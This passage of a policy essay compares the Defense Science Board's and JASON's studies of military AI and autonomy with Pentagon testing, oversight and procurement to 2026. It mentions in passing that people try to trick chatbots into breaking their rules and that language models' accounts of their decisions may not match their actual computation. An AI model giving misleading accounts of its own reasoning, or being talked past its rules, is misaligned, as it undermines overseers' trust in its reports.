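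The Board also wanted small, frequent upgrades that engineers could install without "full system regression testing", which means repeating all the old tests. Skipping those tests seems unwise for neural networks. If JASON was right about the weights, a retrained network may behave differently on unusual inputs, so engineers should rerun the old tests and the old attacks. They can automate much of this when testing the software alone, but repeating trials at sea would be expensive.

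The Board also recommended that every autonomous programme have a plan for explaining its safety measures and audit trails to the public, and that officials draw on the Army's experience of engaging the public over the destruction of chemical weapons. This could reduce unjustified suspicion, but it would not prevent adversarial errors such as the misclassified panda image. A programme that published the results of attacks on its own software would give the public better reason to trust it.

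### Near term or immature?

The two studies disagreed more about timing than about remedies. In a table of forecasts, the Board listed observability, directability, "transparent decision logic" and trust calibration "under defined conditions" as likely in the near term, without saying how many years that meant. About seven months later, JASON described verification as immature and attributed deep learning's weakness on the "ilities" to something fundamental about the networks.

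The phrase "under defined conditions" makes the Board's forecast about trust easier to defend. A company can learn how far to rely on a robot that always works in the same warehouse. Transparent logic is harder to reconcile with JASON's view. The Board may have been thinking partly of rule-based software, whose steps a person can read. But the Board also acknowledged that the "reasoning" of deep neural networks could be strikingly different from a human's, and most of the progress in AI since 2016 has come from such networks.

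So far JASON has been closer to the truth. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a large network, and language models can give fluent accounts of their own decisions. But these accounts may not match the calculation that produced the answer, so they fall short of the explanation the Board wanted commanders to have.

### Did the Board neglect catastrophe?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* criticised the Board for not considering catastrophic failures in any depth. The article also quoted the Board's requirement that people be able to tell whether a deployed system is working reliably and within its competence, and to act if it is not.

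In the Board's defence, it also warned of "high-regret" outcomes and of enemies who might "mis-train" a learning system by showing it misleading situations. It recognised that an enemy could exploit safety features, such as an automatic return to base. Micah Zenko, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, emphasised the Board's concern with unintended consequences and its proposals for early red teaming and simulation.

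The criticism still seems fair. The Board's chapter on trust describes methods for finding weaknesses, but it does not trace a serious military accident from cause to consequence or estimate how likely one would be. The Board could have started from evidence in its own 2012 study. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, that study warned that autonomous designs could be "brittle" and linked new ways of failing to friendly-fire deaths.

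The JASON report explained one technical failure in detail and observed that mistakes have more serious consequences in military systems, but it took the subject little further. Neither study discussed at length what happens when many machines share the same flaw. A pattern that fools one vehicle's network will probably fool every vehicle running the same software, whereas human lookouts tend to make different mistakes.

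### Hardened classifiers in 2026

Researchers have made networks much more resistant to this kind of attack, but the hardened networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs. In *VanillaBench* (2026), hardened networks correctly labelled 50% to 84% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and 26% to 64% under attack. An ordinary reference network correctly labelled 93.58% of the unattacked photographs. Hardening reduced ordinary accuracy even when the networks compared had the same design. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to four steps out of 255, compared with about one step for the panda.

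One of the better hardened networks scored 78.80% on ordinary pictures and 62.12% on attacked ones. If the reference network gets every attacked picture wrong, the hardened network makes fewer mistakes overall only when an enemy has tampered with more than about 19% of the pictures. This calculation counts all errors as equally bad, which JASON warned against, so a buyer might reasonably accept the hardened network at a much lower rate of attack.

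*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes similar results for other networks, all tested on the same 1,000 images. One network's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 38.8% under attack, and another's from 75.0% to 53.6%. As the title indicates, a network that resists attack does not necessarily categorise things as people do, so hardening a network may not remove the first of the Board's barriers.

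### How the Pentagon tests AI now

According to *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published in October 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy of that January gives priority to speed. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in mid-2025, asking each about one use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks.

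GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The answers are still worrying, because both JASON and the Board expected systems to need correction after entering service, and an office without monitoring may not find out that its classifier needs retraining.

The department's programme for such safeguards, Responsible AI, is short of staff. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the programme's 2022 plan were unfinished, according to EconoTimes.

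The Board had asked the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to invent new tests for learning software. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to that office. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 a year earlier. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings.

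*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active projects in a fast-track procurement scheme. These figures cover weapons in general, and AI may have fared better or worse. The Board had described faster adoption and better testing as interdependent, but the department has pursued faster adoption while cutting the staff who oversee the tests.

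The department has also been slow to follow the Board's advice to build, test and change systems in repeated cycles. In a separate review, GAO found that many weapon programmes still use a slow, linear approach to development. The department agreed to GAO's recommendation to revise its testing policies so that testers have a say in procurement plans from the start, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in March 2026.

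## Commercial technology and where each report would spend defence money

Both studies accepted that companies had moved ahead of the Pentagon in AI. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to adapt commercial products quickly and fund what the market would not provide, and it estimated the cost of fifteen projects and contests. JASON, which gave no cost estimates, wanted the Pentagon to keep enough in-house expertise to judge what companies were selling.

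### What industry could supply

The Board collected examples of companies already doing what the military wanted to do. Payment card software checked more than 1,200 transactions a second and detected fraud within 10 milliseconds. One warehouse operator packed up its robots and shelves, moved them and set them up at a new site within 48 hours, while similar moves took infantry units 144 hours.

Adversaries could buy commercial technology too. On the Chinese website Alibaba, the Board found a $400 drone with satellite navigation, a thermal sensor and room for a 1 kg load. China also had an undersea vehicle, the Haiyan, that could travel 1,000 km and stay out for 30 days. Buying commercial technology would therefore do little more than keep the United States level with its rivals. To gain an advantage, it had to adopt the technology faster or add something that rivals could not buy.

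The Board seems to have taken some sales claims at face value. It listed IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments within 30 seconds, among its commercial successes. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of the system's advice as unsafe and incorrect. JASON had this kind of mistake in mind when it said the department needed its own research and experts to be a "smart buyer".

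### What industry would not supply

The Board gave three reasons why the market would not meet every military need. A company can arrange the environment to suit its machines, for instance by putting markers on a warehouse floor, but troops have to work in places they have not prepared or mapped. There may also be nobody on hand to take over the hard parts of a job, as with the truck convoy. Finally, few commercial products face an intelligent enemy trying to defeat them.

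The last of these is less true than it was. People constantly try to trick commercial chatbots into breaking their rules, so AI companies now employ teams to attack their own models. In Ukraine, both sides have adapted cheap commercial drones and parts to survive jamming, though the armies and their suppliers paid for most of that work, much as the Board expected.

### What JASON would reuse

JASON pointed out that the department could start from image-recognition networks that others had trained and published. The early layers of such a network detect features useful in almost any picture. Engineers can leave those layers fixed and retrain the last few on a small set of military images.

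JASON said this needs less data because the last, "fully connected" layers have far fewer weights to train. Those layers actually hold about 90% of the 138 million weights in VGG16, the network JASON used as an example. The method still works because engineers can replace just the final layer, which needs only 4,096 × 10, or about 41,000, weights to tell ten types of vehicle apart.

Reuse also creates a security risk that JASON did not mention in this passage. An enemy can download the same public network and practise attacks on it that may also work on the military version.

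The department could buy most of its hardware off the shelf too. In JASON's comparison, an 18-core server processor trained a standard image network at 100 images a second. A single graphics processor (GPU) trained it at 2,938 images a second, and a cluster of eight GPUs at 19,053.

Special chips made more sense for running a trained network, especially in small devices. Running a network takes about a third as much computation per image as training it, and 8-bit numbers are accurate enough. A special chip can also skip multiplications by zero. If 30% of the incoming signals and 10% of the weights in a layer are non-zero, only about 3% of the multiplications (0.3 × 0.1) are needed. JASON wanted the department to look for military devices that would benefit from such chips before building any.

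### Why size mattered

JASON also found that leading AI research was increasingly limited to large organisations, because it required large labelled data sets and many GPUs. It reported that in 2016 designers chose networks that 8 to 16 GPUs could train within two weeks. Training time grows with the size of the network multiplied by the size of the data set, so if both double, the designer needs four times the computing power to finish in the same time. After ten such doublings, the designer needs about a million times as much.

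This finding has held up well, since a handful of companies now train the leading models. It also creates a difficulty for JASON's advice to fund basic research, because that money goes largely to universities, which cannot match those companies' computing. JASON's answer was a shared service modelled on MOSIS, which lets researchers split the cost of manufacturing experimental chips. The Pentagon would give its researchers labelled data and access to large GPU systems. JASON did not say how large these systems would be, so it is hard to tell whether they would have kept anyone near the front of the field.

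### The Board's price list

The Board proposed ten demonstrations and five "stretch problems", hard challenges meant to attract outside developers. Because budgets were tight, it chose not to recommend major new programmes.

| Project | Board's estimate | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations** | | |
| Warning of cyber attacks | $50m over 3 years | 50 |
| Onboard processing of sensor data | $80m over 3 years | 80 |
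| Intelligence from seized phones and computers | $20–30m over 2–3 years | 20–30 |
| Managing the radio spectrum | $400m over 5 years, plus $180m over 3 | 580 |
| Clearing sea mines | $60m a year for 3 years | 180 |
| Automated cyber response | $50m a year for 2–3 years | 100–150 |
| Undersea minefield | $60m over 3 years | 60 |
| Drones supporting ground troops | $40m over 3 years | 40 |
| Predictive logistics | $10m over 2 years | 10 |
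| Movable robotic warehouse | $30m over 3 years | 30 |
| *All ten demonstrations* | | *1,150–1,210* |
| **Stretch problems** | | |
| Forecasting social movements | $75m over 4 years | 75 |
| Swarm games | $25m a year, no end date | Open-ended |
| Detecting intrusions on the Internet of Things | $80m over 5 years | 80 |
| Vehicles that keep working under cyber attack | $60m for six annual contests | 60 |
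| Planning air operations | $25m a year until it succeeds | Open-ended |
| *The three with fixed totals* | | *215* |

The fixed items total between $1.365 billion and $1.425 billion, and five years of both open-ended contests would add $250 million. For these totals, annual sums were multiplied by the number of years, and the low and high ends of the ranges were added separately. If everything had started at once, with spending spread evenly, the first year would have cost about $450 million, compared with the almost $3 billion a year the department was then spending on unmanned aircraft.

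Most of the projects are small, but one, on managing radio frequencies, would cost $580 million, about half the total for the demonstrations. The military planned its use of frequencies largely by hand and in advance. The Board wanted the services to build prototypes that could negotiate frequencies as conditions changed, while DARPA worked out how to do the same for thousands of friendly and hostile systems. At that price, the project looks a lot like the major new programme that the Board said it was avoiding.

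The Board gave no price for any of its first eleven recommendations, which cover matters such as testing, staffing and management, though it wrote that they were far more important and urgent than any single programme.

### How the contests would work

The Board wanted stretch problems to be "hard-but-not-too-hard". Its model was DARPA's Grand Challenges, which offered cash prizes for driverless vehicles that could cross a desert and, in a later contest, drive in traffic. Organisers would define success simply and let competitors decide how to achieve it. Repeated rounds would let later teams learn from early failures. Commanders, testers and policy officials would take part from the beginning to learn what the technology was good for before the department bought it.

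Many of the details are sensible. In the two cyber contests, a successful defender would win ten times as much as a successful attacker, because defence is harder. In the air-planning contest, at least two teams would compete to produce a complete plan in twelve hours, then six, then one. After each round, the lead companies could replace their subcontractors.

The contest on social movements is much weaker. To qualify, a system would receive historical data that ended before an event, such as the start of the fighting in Ukraine, and would have to include what happened next among its likely outcomes. Qualifiers would then analyse current events. Since nobody would yet know how those would turn out, judges would award prizes for persuasive explanations and for a full range of possible futures. A system could do well by listing many outcomes and arguing for them eloquently. Judges could instead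 wait a year and score each system by the probability it had assigned to what happened.

### JASON's recommendations as a spending plan

JASON's six recommendations mostly pay for knowledge and resources that many projects could share. The Board tied most of its money to particular missions.

| JASON's recommendation, all unpriced | Nearest proposal from the Board |
|---|---|
| Follow and fund basic research in the fastest-moving areas of AI | Track technology worldwide; unpriced |
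| Develop AI engineering as a discipline, with a focus on the "ilities" | New methods for testing and software design; unpriced |
| Keep AGI research modest and give significant support to AI that augments people | Help for air planners, $25m a year |
| Label the military's own data and save operational data for research | A database of world events, within the $75m contest |
| Give researchers shared data and computing | Test ranges and simulators for each contest |
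| Look for uses of AI in small devices, and consider special chips if they exist | Onboard sensing, $80m |

JASON's approach to data seems better value. The Board noted that the government often paid several times for the same data, and reported that one programme manager suspected it had more than 100 separate contracts for Twitter data. A shared collection would avoid some of that waste. But the Board's list is specific enough for a budget official to act on immediately, whereas JASON advises investing in research without specifying how much.

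### Committees and people

The Board considered putting autonomy under a large central office like the one that had countered roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, which had a big permanent staff and controlled its own money. The Board thought such offices were the surest way to speed up progress but had trouble handing finished systems over to the military services. It preferred an executive committee of senior officials from the services and defence agencies, like one that had overseen stealth technology. The committee would settle disputes about money and policy, and each service would appoint an advocate for autonomous systems.

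To build up expertise, the Board wanted military and civilian staff to work in companies for months at a time, and company engineers to join exercises in the field. Some reservists could do their annual training at technology firms. JASON focused on a smaller group, the programme officers who choose and supervise research, and wanted enough of them with real knowledge of AI to cover the areas where it was advancing fastest. The Board's exchanges would spread familiarity with the technology more widely, but judging whether a research proposal is sound or merely fashionable takes the specialists JASON wanted, and a few months at a company may not prepare an officer to do it.

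The Board also called for a "counter autonomous systems community" to develop defences, which would build imitations of enemy systems as targets and keep a permanent team looking for their weaknesses. The Board argued that in cyber and electronic warfare the United States had concentrated on attack, neglected its own protection, and was now spending large sums on patches. The call to develop defences against autonomous systems was among the Board's best advice, since cheap drones became one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine within a decade.

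### What the Pentagon later built

Several later programmes resemble proposals in one of the reports. This is weak evidence of influence, partly because some of the Board's proposals extended existing work. The Office of Naval Research, for instance, was already trying to combine finding and destroying mines in a single mission.

Project Maven began in April 2017, three months after JASON's report. It used computer vision to analyse drone video and depended on people labelling footage, which fits JASON's advice on data. It also addressed the Board's complaint that analysts were still reviewing video by hand. But any official who had followed progress in image recognition could have had the same idea without reading either report.

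In June 2018 the department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI across the services and provide common tools and data. In 2022 it merged the centre into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The shared tools resemble JASON's fifth recommendation, but the structure is closer to the central office that the Board considered and rejected.

Replicator came closer to the Board's ideas. The Pentagon announced it in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of affordable, expendable drones (Defense One, 2026). The Board had imagined swarms of machines cheap enough to lose, and a committee of senior officials oversaw Replicator, much as the Board had recommended for autonomy in general. The programme struggled despite this oversight, which Defense One blames on stalled progress, criticised by Congress, and the lack of a permanent home or steady funding. In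 late 2025 the department moved the work to Special Operations Command after Replicator had trouble meeting its targets (DroneXL, 2026).

### The 2027 budget request

Replicator's successor is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise DAWG's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, as part of a $75 billion request for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The amount requested for DAWG is about 120 times what everything on the Board's list would have cost in its first year.

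The comparison is loose because the Board was estimating the cost of experiments, whereas the request was much broader. The Pentagon told Task & Purpose that the request, which it put at $53.6 billion, covered "all unmanned efforts", including buying, operating and maintaining systems and training people to use them. It also said the request "consolidates" oversight, so some of the 240-fold increase is probably existing work under a new heading.

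DAWG's method resembles the Board's advice to experiment with commercial systems in military conditions. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described the group as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' products and gives them immediate feedback, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The organisation around it was still changing. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes a planned "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, under an existing command. By September, Secretary Hegseth was proposing a full combatant command.

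### Buying from the AI companies

In June and July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The combined ceiling was $800 million, more than half the total of the Board's fixed-price list. The department was buying access to general-purpose models, as one would expect if JASON was right that only large organisations could do the leading work.

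The companies' terms of use then became a problem. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told officials to write contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued in March.

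Neither study planned for a supplier that would sell its product for some purposes but not others. The Board's three reasons concern what commercial technology can do, and JASON's smart buyer mainly needs to know whether a product works. Google gave an early sign of the problem in 2018, when it decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested. Traditional arms manufacturers depend heavily on government orders and have little reason to refuse them. A company with a large civilian business can refuse more easily, and the department cannot quickly build a replacement for a model that only a few companies know how to train. Agreements with several of these companies give the department some protection, unless they all insist on the same limits.
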